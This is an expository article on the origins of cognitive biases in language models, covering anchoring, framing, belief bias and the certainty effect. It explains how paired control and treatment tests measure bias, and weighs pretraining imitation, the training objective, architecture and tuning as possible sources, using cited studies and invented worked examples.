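# Whether language model biases come from human text, training objectives or feedback tuning

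## What a reasoning bias is and how a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to act as assistants. Some of the mistakes these models make follow a pattern. For example, a model may shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number, or accept a faulty argument because the conclusion is true. Psychologists have known for decades that people make both mistakes. Other patterns, such as a preference for whichever answer is listed first, look less human. The origin of all these patterns is disputed, because a model is trained in several stages and a bias could enter at any of them.

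A reasoning bias is a systematic shift in a model's judgment caused by a feature of the prompt (the text the model receives) that should not affect the answer. Much of the research uses the term "cognitive bias", from psychology, for the same thing.

### Measuring a bias with paired questions

Researchers test for a reasoning bias by asking the same question in two versions, a neutral control and a treatment that adds only the feature suspected of causing the bias. Any consistent difference between the answers must then come from that feature.

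Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 such pairs, covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios, and ran them on 20 models. In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager who chooses what share of a budget to set aside to promote a new service. The control version offers eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment version adds an earlier question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reuse these tests and give an example in which the manager allocates testing equipment and the anchor is 74%.

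Suppose a model answers the budget question with 40% in the control version, and with 60% after the question about 74%. The bias score divides the shift by the larger of the two answers:

bias score = (treatment − control) / larger answer = (60 − 40) / 60 = 0.33

The score lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means a shift in the direction found in people, a negative value means a shift in the opposite direction, and zero means no shift. For biases where people shift downwards, the formula flips the sign.

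One pair proves little, so researchers average over many. Here are four, all with invented answers:

| Budget | Control | Treatment | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 40% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Staff training | 50% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Travel | 30% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Repairs | 60% | 50% | −0.17 |
| Average | 45% | 52.5% | 0.11 |

This model anchors weakly. Scoring the averaged answers instead gives a slightly different figure, 7.5 / 52.5 = 0.14. Because of the division, a move from 10% to 30% scores 0.67, while an equally large move from 70% to 90% scores only 0.22. Malberg and colleagues also have a more general formula, which measures how far each answer lies from a reference point. If the reference is 70%, the option closest to the anchor, the advertising pair scores 0.67 instead of 0.33. Scores are therefore comparable only when they are calculated with the same formula.

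For questions that ask for a choice between options instead of a number, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) takes the proportion of treatment questions in which a model picks the option the bias favours and subtracts the same proportion for control questions. A model that picks that option in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions scores 0.20.

On the 2024 tests, anchoring averaged 0.39 over the 20 models and ranged from −0.05 to 0.67. Most of the other biases also ran in the human direction, though two of the 30 were strongly negative on average. The biases of newer models look less human. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026) tested seven models released in 2025 or later on six biases and found anchoring in the human direction, but in every model four of the other five biases ran in the opposite direction. A reversed shift is still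 a reasoning bias, because the irrelevant feature changes the answer.

It can be hard to decide what "should not matter". A manager who is asked "more than 74%?" might reasonably take the number as a hint about what is normal. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, avoid this problem by opening the prompt with a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on some number, which is clearly not advice. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) presents identical numbers either as the output of a random generator or as coming from a reliable source, because moving towards a number can be sensible only in the second case.

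### Random errors, ignorance and stereotypes

Random errors go in both directions and average out over many questions. Malberg and colleagues checked this with a dummy model that picked its answers at random, and its anchoring score was 0.00. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model reasons well. The smallest Llama model in their test had surprisingly low scores, but it also failed to choose an option in 33% of cases.

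Lack of knowledge is also distinct from bias. A model that does not know how old Gandhi was when he died will get the question wrong whether or not the prompt includes an irrelevant number from a slot machine. Owusu and Feldman gave six fairly small Llama and Qwen models 50 factual questions, each with nine candidate answers, and measured how much probability shifted between the answers when the irrelevant number was added. The shift was smaller on questions where the models were more certain to begin with, by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each standard deviation of certainty. Accuracy made no detectable difference after controlling for certainty, and they write that confidently incorrect models resist anchoring as well as accurate ones do. Fifty questions is a small sample, although the main results held up on 99.

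A reasoning bias is a tendency for an irrelevant feature to affect a judgment, whatever the subject, whereas a social stereotype is a generalised belief about a group of people that is wrong in its content. The two overlap in practice. Malberg and colleagues distinguish cognitive biases from gender and political ones, yet they include stereotyping among their 30 tests, and the 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues reuses that test. Totals over the whole collection therefore include a little social bias.

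### Four classic biases

Experiments on language models return again and again to four biases from psychology:

- Anchoring is over-reliance on a number that appears before an estimate, even an arbitrary one.
- The framing effect means reaching different conclusions from logically equivalent descriptions, as when a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with a 10% mortality rate.
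- Belief bias means judging whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable.
- The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over a risky one that is worth more on average.

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) defines the correct response to framing as an answer that does not change with the wording. Belief bias and the certainty effect need slightly more elaborate treatment and control pairs, which *Instructed to Bias* adapts from classic human experiments. For belief bias, the treatment argument is that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the transparent gems might not include any diamonds. The control has the same form but uses made-up words such as "zint" and "thade", so there is no prior belief about the conclusion to influence the answer.

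For the certainty effect, the treatment offers a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 (worth $3,200 on average) and a certain $3,000. The control divides both chances by four, so the choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 (worth $800) and a 25% chance of $3,000 (worth $750). In the human experiments that Itzhak and colleagues follow, people tended to choose the larger prize in the control and the certain $3,000 in the treatment. A cautious person could defend taking the certain money, but switching is harder to defend because the only difference between the two pairs is that both chances are four times as large in the treatment.

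### Pretraining and the base model

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of T tokens, written w₁ to w with subscript T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the text. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to lower the average per token.

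Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the scale of training, because its developers published the data and checkpoints from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They were then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to help them handle long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days, and all later training took about 9 days.

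The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given and so does not necessarily answer a question. A question on a web page may well be part of a list of questions, so another question is a good prediction of what comes next. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The base model might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, whereas the tuned version explained in simple words that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

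This behaviour makes bias harder to measure. In the first trials for *Instructed to Bias*, base models kept asking questions, so Itzhak and colleagues compared the probabilities that these models gave to a fixed set of answers. For tuned models, they could read the written answer. Comparing the two kinds of model therefore means partly comparing two ways of extracting an answer, and a latent bias, one stored in the weights, might not appear as an observed bias in what the model writes.

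Recent base models complicate this further, because some have already been trained on the kind of material used to train assistants. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the second part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for later stages.

### Instruction tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

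Their remedy started with instruction tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. The loss at this stage is typically still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes when describing a later recipe, but the text now consists of requests followed by suitable responses.

Preference tuning came next. First, the model produced between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the contractors ranked them. A second network, the reward model, was trained on these rankings to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The language model then answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned version. This process is called reinforcement learning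 from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model's training data was somewhat noisy. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model.

Human raters preferred the answers of the biggest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, even though the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Much of the dispute about biases is over whether they, too, were mostly present before tuning.

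Many recent models also go through reasoning training. The model writes intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the final answer is correct. A fixed rule can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so no reward model is needed to predict what people would prefer. The usual order is instruction tuning, preference tuning, then reasoning training, and Ettinger and colleagues followed it for Olmo 3 Think. They also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which helps researchers see what the skipped stages contribute.

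Such experiments need access to the base model, which developers often withhold. For example, Itzhak and colleagues could test only the tuned version of GPT-4. Much of the evidence on where biases come from therefore concerns open models that are considerably smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### What each token can draw on

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which tokens share information through a mechanism called attention. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. At each layer, attention gives a weight to every token in view and mixes in its information in proportion to that weight. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the weight of all later tokens to zero, so each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, the network could copy the next token during training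 instead of learning to predict it.

In the slot-machine prompt, the number comes first, so the model can use it when processing the question about Gandhi but can't use the question when processing the number. Swapping the two sentences would reverse this. T5, an older Google model used in several bias experiments, is a partial exception because the half of its network that reads the prompt processes each word using the text both before and after it.

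### Four candidate sources

According to the imitation account, human writing contains biased judgments, and a model that learns to predict the writing learns the biases too. A second account is that next-token prediction itself causes bias, because it may favour a likely continuation, such as a familiar phrase or a number that has just appeared, even where sound reasoning would lead to a different one. The architectural account is that the causal mask and other parts of the transformer may give some positions in the prompt more influence than others, whatever the text contains. Instruction and preference tuning may also add distortions. *CogBias* (2026), a set of bias tests, attributes one of its four families of bias to training such as RLHF.

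## What it means for a bias to come from a training stage

Each of these four accounts is a causal claim. Saying that a bias comes from preference tuning, for example, means that the bias would be different if the preference tuning had been different and everything else had stayed the same. This is a comparison between the model the developer trained and one that usually doesn't exist.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, turn this comparison into a definition:

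effect of a stage = behaviour of the finished model − behaviour of the same model trained without that stage

If a tuned model has a bias score of 0.30 and would have scored 0.10 without preference tuning, the effect of preference tuning is 0.20. The score without preference tuning is normally unknown, and the surest way to find it is to repeat the training with that stage skipped. Zhang and colleagues did this for some fairly small models to check a method that needs less computation and estimates a stage's effect from records of the original training run. For a Gemma 3 model that they tuned in three stages to detect toxic comments, the estimates correlated with the retraining results at between 0.86 and 0.98. They leave open whether the method works for large models. They also show that the possible error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage in question,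 so the earliest stages, starting with pretraining, are the hardest to assess.

A network without pretraining can't write sensible text, so in a trivial sense pretraining causes every bias. The useful comparison is with a model pretrained on different text or with a different objective. For tuning, it makes sense to compare a model either with an untuned one or with one tuned differently, but the two comparisons can give different answers. If any tuning would increase a bias, skipping tuning lowers the bias score while changing the tuning data does not.

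The phrase "everything else the same" is also somewhat ambiguous. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the model's own answers, so a different pretraining would have changed the preference data as well. Bias scores can also vary by chance. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated instruction tuning in their 2025 study with only the random seed changed, some scores rose from near zero to much higher values.

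### Installing, amplifying and surfacing a bias

Even if tuning makes the difference, it could do so in several ways. Take anchoring:

- Tuning installs the bias if the base model's estimates do not depend on the irrelevant number at all, and the tuning examples teach the model to use whatever the user mentions.
- Tuning amplifies the bias if a small shift in the base model becomes a larger one.
- Tuning surfaces the bias if the base model already has the disposition but doesn't show it, perhaps because it continues with more questions instead of giving an estimate.

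Better tuning data should prevent a bias that tuning installed, but one that tuning surfaced would probably return with any tuning that gets the model to answer.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw a similar line for abilities. They ask whether training makes the model more likely to do something that was already within its reach, or extends that reach. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting from the base model, the ideal result is

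tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Imagine that a base model gives a biased answer 1% of the time and a sound one 99% of the time, and that the reward for the biased answer is higher by 5β. The odds of 1 to 99 are multiplied by e⁵, about 148, and the biased answer's probability rises to 60%. This looks like new behaviour, although the training has only reweighted what was there. Li and Liu therefore suggest sampling the base model many times. In 128 attempts, an answer with a probability of 1% has a 72% chance of turning up at least once.

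*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on tasks that require several steps with software tools. On a simulated shopping site, post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B solved every time from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share that the model never solved in 128 attempts from 12% to 44%. The post-trained version did better on a single attempt. If biases behave in the same way, a mild bias in a base model could appear almost every time after tuning, but the study measured task success, not bias.

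Researchers have to adapt the sampling test for biases by measuring how a base model's answers shift between control and treatment. A base model will sometimes pick the option nearest the anchor even when the prompt contains no anchor, so finding that answer among the samples doesn't show an anchoring bias.

Tuning can also do more than one of these things at once. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 study, identified an internal direction associated with the assistant persona in two tuned models, then pushed their base models along it. The base models began to write as helpful human characters. The researchers infer that the persona is mainly inherited from pretraining, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

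### Latent and observed bias

A bias can surface only if it is already latent in the model. Itzhak and colleagues use "latent bias" only for patterns acquired during pretraining. But tuning also changes the weights, so the term has to cover dispositions from any stage if we are asking which stage they came from.

The distinction between latent and observed bias is hard to test because a model's answers show only observed bias. If a base model shows no shift, someone who believes it has a latent one can always reply that the test failed to bring it out. That belief is testable only if they can say in advance which conditions would bring out the shift.

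A few examples of the answer format might be enough to bring out a bias in a base model. In the 2023 study *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak and colleagues gave base models examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, before the real question. The base Mistral model's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, close to the 0.29 its tuned version scored without examples. This looks like surfacing, in which tuning brings out a bias the base model already had, but the other base models' scores stayed low.

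In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of tuned models' biases in the internal activations of the matching base models. They gave the tuned models prompts with misleading cues, such as a user's wrong suggestion, and sorted the prompts by whether the model abandoned a correct answer. They then fed the same prompts to the base models and tested whether the activations separated the two groups. Because the questions in the two groups might differ in difficulty, they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted the result. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the cue added only 0.01 to 0.09 in four of the five base models. The equivalent signal in the tuned models was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance, and they conclude that tuning amplifies a weak existing signal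 three- to fivefold.

The ratio is rough because the base figure is relative to prompts without cues, while the tuned figure is relative to random directions. A detectable trace also may not affect the model's answers. The test reads only the last position in the prompt, so it could miss a disposition stored elsewhere.

### Traps in comparing base and tuned models

The answer format alone can hide a base model's abilities. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B answered 91.5% and 90.0% of open-ended questions correctly, but only 62.5% and 68.5% of multiple-choice ones. The gap also depends on how far training has gone. In the training run studied in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), the model became competent at completing a sentence with a fact after 70,000 steps and at multiple choice after 99,000. It could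 not reliably verify a statement until the final part of pretraining.

Using the same prompt for both models does not solve this. Oh and colleagues gave base models a simple system prompt and more forgiving rules for reading their output, which raised average single-attempt success on one tool-use test from 5.6% to 15.6%. The same help made post-trained models perform worse. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that its shared sentence-completion prompts may have been unfair to the tuned models. Tuned models also depend on the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found that without the template, small tuned models largely went back to describing themselves the way base models do.

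A second trap is scoring base models by answer probabilities and tuned models by their written answers. This is the usual practice according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, and *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, follows it. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of scoring method can matter in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They tested 95 models on multiple-choice questions, both by asking for the answer and by turning each option into a statement and checking which one the model gave the highest probability. Tuning improved the prompted answers considerably but hardly changed the ranking of statements. Scoring the options after the original question gave results similar to prompting. This is closer to what Itzhak and colleagues did with base models in 2023, so their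 comparison is less lopsided than it might seem.

Scoring a fixed list of answers returns a result even when the model was about to write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, asked chat models to choose one of five numbers as a forecast, in a prompt that also quoted a multiple-choice question. In one case the model put almost all its probability on the letter A, and the five numbers together received about five parts in a trillion. Rescaling those five probabilities to add up to 1 still produces an ordinary-looking forecast. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the total probability of the permitted answers, because a low total is a warning sign.

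Flaws other than guessing can also keep a bias score low. In the 2023 tests, the original GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever the options were. Flan-T5, a tuned version of T5, chose the more expensive product nearly 100% of the time in one control condition, so the treatment could hardly increase that share.

Other base models besides Olmo 3 have trained on assistant-style text. Šekrst notes that the pretraining text of OLMo 2 includes transcripts of conversations with assistants, while the older text collection used to train the Pythia models predates the spread of such transcripts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that the Llama and Mistral base models may also have trained on other models' output. A bias in such a base model could come indirectly from the tuning of an earlier assistant, which is one possible explanation for an unusually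 suggestible Qwen base model.

One proposed remedy for unequal preparation is to train both models on the task before testing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that on reasoning tasks the outcome depends heavily on the choice of training data. In research on the origin of biases, this preparation is also a problem because it is itself tuning and could add the bias being studied.

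### A base model at zero and a tuned model at 0.3

An invented example shows how these traps affect a study's conclusion. Researchers give a base model and its tuned version 200 invalid arguments. Half use made-up words (the control), and half have believable conclusions (the treatment). The correct answer is always "invalid".

| Model | Says "valid" in control | Says "valid" in treatment | Accuracy in control | Bias score |
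|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Tuned | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80% | 0.30 |

The tuned model clearly shows a belief bias. If the researchers tested both models in the same way, they can also say that tuning changed the score. They can't say that tuning introduced the bias, because the base model performs at chance and may be guessing.

Suppose the base model evaluates the argument in 10% of cases, with the same bias as the tuned model, and guesses in the other 90%. It will then label 50% of the treatment arguments and 47% of the control arguments "valid", for an expected score of 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. With 100 arguments of each type, the standard error is about 0.07, so a measured score of zero would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.015, half the expected score, would take roughly 2,200 arguments of each type. In this scenario, tuning has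 increased the score tenfold only by teaching the model to do the task.

The result fits equally well with a base model that has no belief bias. Limiting the analysis to questions the base model answers correctly would not help, since a model that guesses gets half of all questions right by luck. A base model that scored 80% in the control and still had a bias score of zero would be much better evidence that tuning installed the bias. A finding that the bias disappears with different tuning data would also be much better evidence, provided the model remains as competent.

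### What each source predicts

Comparing base and tuned models is only one of the available tests. The four sources also make different predictions about untrained networks, the direction of a bias, and the effect of how probable an answer is as a piece of text:

| Test | Imitation of human text | Next-token prediction | Architecture | Instruction and preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an untrained network have the bias? | No | No | Yes | No |
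| Does the base model have it? | Yes, though perhaps only latently | Yes | Yes, unless training offsets it | No, or only weakly |
| Does it run in the human direction? | Yes | Only where the likely continuation matches the human error | Only by coincidence | Only if the examples or raters lean that way |
| Does it follow the probability of the output? | Only as far as human writing makes the biased answer common | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
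| Does it change with the tuning data? | Little | Little | Little | Yes |

No single row is enough to establish where a bias comes from. An untrained network produces gibberish, so researchers can only measure how much each position influences its output. The architecture could also make certain biases easier to learn without producing them before training. A bias in the same direction as the human one is consistent with both imitation and preference tuning, because the raters are human. Imitation and next-token prediction are the hardest to separate, since a model imitates text by predicting its tokens. The ideal experiment would change either the text or the objective while holding the other fixed. For tuning, the nearest practical equivalent is to swap the instruction data between two base models.

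A bias can also come from several sources at once. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of earlier research, attributes cognitive biases to three causes: human errors in the pretraining data, architectural features such as the causal mask, and alignment training, which amplifies biases when the raters are biased. The survey cites next-token prediction as a cause of other failures, such as sticking to a learned pattern when the context has changed.

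When training stages interact, their separate effects on a bias may not add up to the total. For example, a model might have a bias score of 0.30 that would fall to 0.05 with either different pretraining text or different tuning data. Each stage then has an effect of 0.25, and together these add up to 0.50, which is more than the original score. Changing either stage would remove most of the bias, but it makes no sense to ask what percentage came from each.

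## Imitation of human text

The simplest explanation for a human-like bias in a language model is that the model learned it from people. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents an open model family, attributes cognitive biases to their "percolation" through the training data. The argument has three steps:

1. People's writing contains biased judgments.
2. A model that predicts this writing well reproduces the judgments.
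3. The habit carries over to questions the model has never seen.

The last step matters because a model could also give a biased answer it had memorized, which would reveal little about how it handles anything new.

### What people write down

Text is a skewed record of what people think and do, because writers leave out what their readers already know and dwell on the unusual. Linguists call this reporting bias. In the standard example, which Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) repeat in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe" because breathing is too obvious to mention. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) also warns that how often an event appears in text is an unreliable guide to how often it happens.

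Kamath and colleagues studied this in image captions. Someone describing a photo of a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", since mentioning the position would suggest that it mattered. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, describe a spatial relation, whereas 3.2% contain the word "black". Open models trained on such captions did badly at spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events, averaging 54 points below people. Larger models and more captions did not solve the problem, because the extra captions leave out the same things, but asking annotators for the missing information helped.

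Models trained only on text can overcome some reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models overcome the kind of reporting bias that comes from words often appearing side by side.

Reporting bias complicates the imitation argument in two ways. It can give a model errors that people don't make, such as treating murder as more common than breathing. It may also keep many human errors out of the training data. People who impulsively take a guaranteed $3,000 over a gamble rarely write about it, while a finance textbook works out the average value of each option. This could help explain a result that Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. When asked to predict how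 people choose between gambles, language models predicted far more rational choices than people make.

### Belief bias in newly written arguments

The best-known evidence for the other two steps comes from *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, a Google DeepMind paper by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024). They gave three kinds of logic problem to people and to five main models, all now several generations old. A content effect is a tendency to reason better when the subject matter supports the logically correct answer, and belief bias is one example. To make sure the problems were not in the models' training data, the researchers wrote new ones.

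In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both were nearly always right, and the content made no detectable difference. The next task used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. People and models were told to assume that the premises were true and to judge only whether the conclusion followed. People and all five models were more accurate when the conclusion was both valid and believable, or neither. Arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even within the same condition.

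Newer models still show the effect when they answer without reasoning first. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested Qwen and Gemma models on a set of 1,280 syllogisms, balanced between true and false conclusions. The table gives accuracy for two of their models and three of the older ones:

| Model | Belief supports logic | Belief opposes logic | Gap in points |
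|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 31 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 58 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99% | 64% | 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 76% | 21 |

The figures for the first three models are derived from the statistical tables in the study's preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), and are based on only 96 answers per model. Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M are base models, so their belief bias cannot come from tuning.

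Another recent estimate is harder to interpret. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) report an average belief bias of 10.8 points over 14 models, from under 2 in the strongest to 46.9 in one of the weakest. But they count arguments made of nonsense words as having unbelievable conclusions, so 64 of the 82 arguments where belief supposedly supports logic are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 where it opposes logic are. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. The large biases reported for weak models may therefore partly reflect a preference for one answer.

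Lampinen and colleagues' hardest problem, the Wason selection task, gives the imitation account less support. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3, the cards the rule mentions. Both people and models do better with realistic rules, such as a minimum drinking age. However, the larger models generally outperformed people and made different mistakes. They chose the 3 less often and were more likely to pick a card like the F, to which the rule does not apply. If the models had learned to reason by copying people, they should have made the human mistake more often. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because some of the models' errors looked more human when the answers were scored another way.

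### Remembering the problem or copying the mistake

Psychology textbooks and websites have discussed the Wason task, its correct answer and the usual wrong one for decades. A model trained on them can give either answer without reasoning. This is called contamination, which means that the training data included the test question or something very close to it.

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran into this problem when they gave GPT-3 twelve classic puzzles. It answered six correctly and made the usual human mistake on the other six, which looks like a strong resemblance to people. They then changed some of the puzzles slightly:

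- In the Wason task with cards A, K, 4 and 7, GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. When the same cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K, which is neither the correct answer nor the common human one.
- A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. GPT-3 gave the intuitive but wrong price of $0.10 for the ball. It gave the same price when the puzzle stated, absurdly, that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat.
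- In a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green, GPT-3 put the probability that a cab in an accident was black at 20%.

The new answers suggest that GPT-3 was relying on the familiar wording. Binz and Schulz concluded that the original results were hard to interpret. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) repeat the warning that a model may just be reporting human-made content.

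Changing the numbers is a cleaner way to separate remembered answers from copied reasoning. Suppose a racket and a shuttlecock cost $2.60 together, and the racket costs $2.00 more. If the shuttlecock costs x, then 2x + 2.00 = 2.60, so x is $0.30. Each wrong answer points to a different cause:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $0.30 | The model solved the problem |
| $0.60 | It subtracted $2.00 from $2.60, the human mistake applied to new numbers |
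| $0.10 | It remembered the usual wrong answer to the original puzzle |
| $0.05 | It remembered the correct answer to the original puzzle |

Among the answers, only the $0.60 one supports the idea that biased habits carry over to new questions. The syllogism results also support it, because the arguments were new.

Binz and Schulz also tested GPT-3 for six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in people's choices between gambles. GPT-3 showed three of them, including the framing and certainty effects. A program generated the prompts, so the exact wording was new, but the gambles followed Kahneman and Tversky's famous problems, and GPT-3's training text could still have included similar ones.

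### Whether a content effect is an error

Using prior knowledge is often sensible. Imagine a reasoner who can't tell whether an argument is valid but knows from experience that half of all arguments are. In this reasoner's experience, 90% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones have a believable conclusion. When the conclusion is believable, the probability that the argument is valid is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

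When the conclusion is unbelievable, the probability drops to 0.17, so someone who has to guess will be right more often if they consider believability. Some psychologists similarly defend human content effects as a fast and usually accurate way to reason about familiar situations when time and memory are limited.

Judging validity requires setting prior knowledge aside, because an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the argument is about. Lampinen and colleagues said so explicitly in their instructions, and their test paired valid and invalid arguments equally with believable and unbelievable conclusions, so believability did not help identify the right answer. If believability still shifts the judgment, that is a reasoning bias as defined here, even if the habit behind it is useful elsewhere. Prior knowledge should count when a user instead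 asks whether to accept a conclusion and the premises are uncertain.

The objection weakens the imitation account more than it weakens the claim that content effects are errors. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their results could arise because models copy poor inferences that people wrote down, or because most text is believable and expecting believable statements helps a model predict it. In the second case, a model could acquire belief bias from text containing only valid arguments, provided that most of their conclusions were true.

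Bertolazzi and colleagues' study of models' internal activations is compatible with both explanations. They found one direction in the activations that separates "valid" from "invalid" judgments and another that separates "true" from "false". The two were quite similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), compared with −0.17 to 0.13 for two control concepts. Adding the "true" direction to the activations could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and models in which the two directions were more alike had larger content effects. The models therefore partly confuse truth with validity, but they could have learned to do this from either bad or good arguments.

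### Training on controlled text

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the training text and see whether the bias changes. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a very small transformer on a million computer-generated equations instead of human writing. Equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50 are the calculations needed to find the average value of a gamble. The researchers used data on English expressions for probability and on payments from British bank accounts to make the probabilities and amounts appear about as often as they do in real life.

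The researchers then used the model's internal representations of gambles to predict what people had chosen in a large set of experiments. These representations explained 70.8% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 21.0% for an untrained version of the network and 51.5% for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of such choices. The representations also contained a distortion similar to the human one, in which mid-range probabilities seem more alike than they are.

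Human-like distortions can therefore arise without any human reasoning to copy, so a match with people is weaker evidence for imitation than it seems. But Zhu and colleagues did not show that the arithmetic model would give biased answers, because it never made a choice. They used a statistical model fitted to the human data to turn its representations into predictions. The realistic frequencies also added little to the predictions, since equations with evenly spread numbers explained 69.3%, although the distortions were then less human-like.

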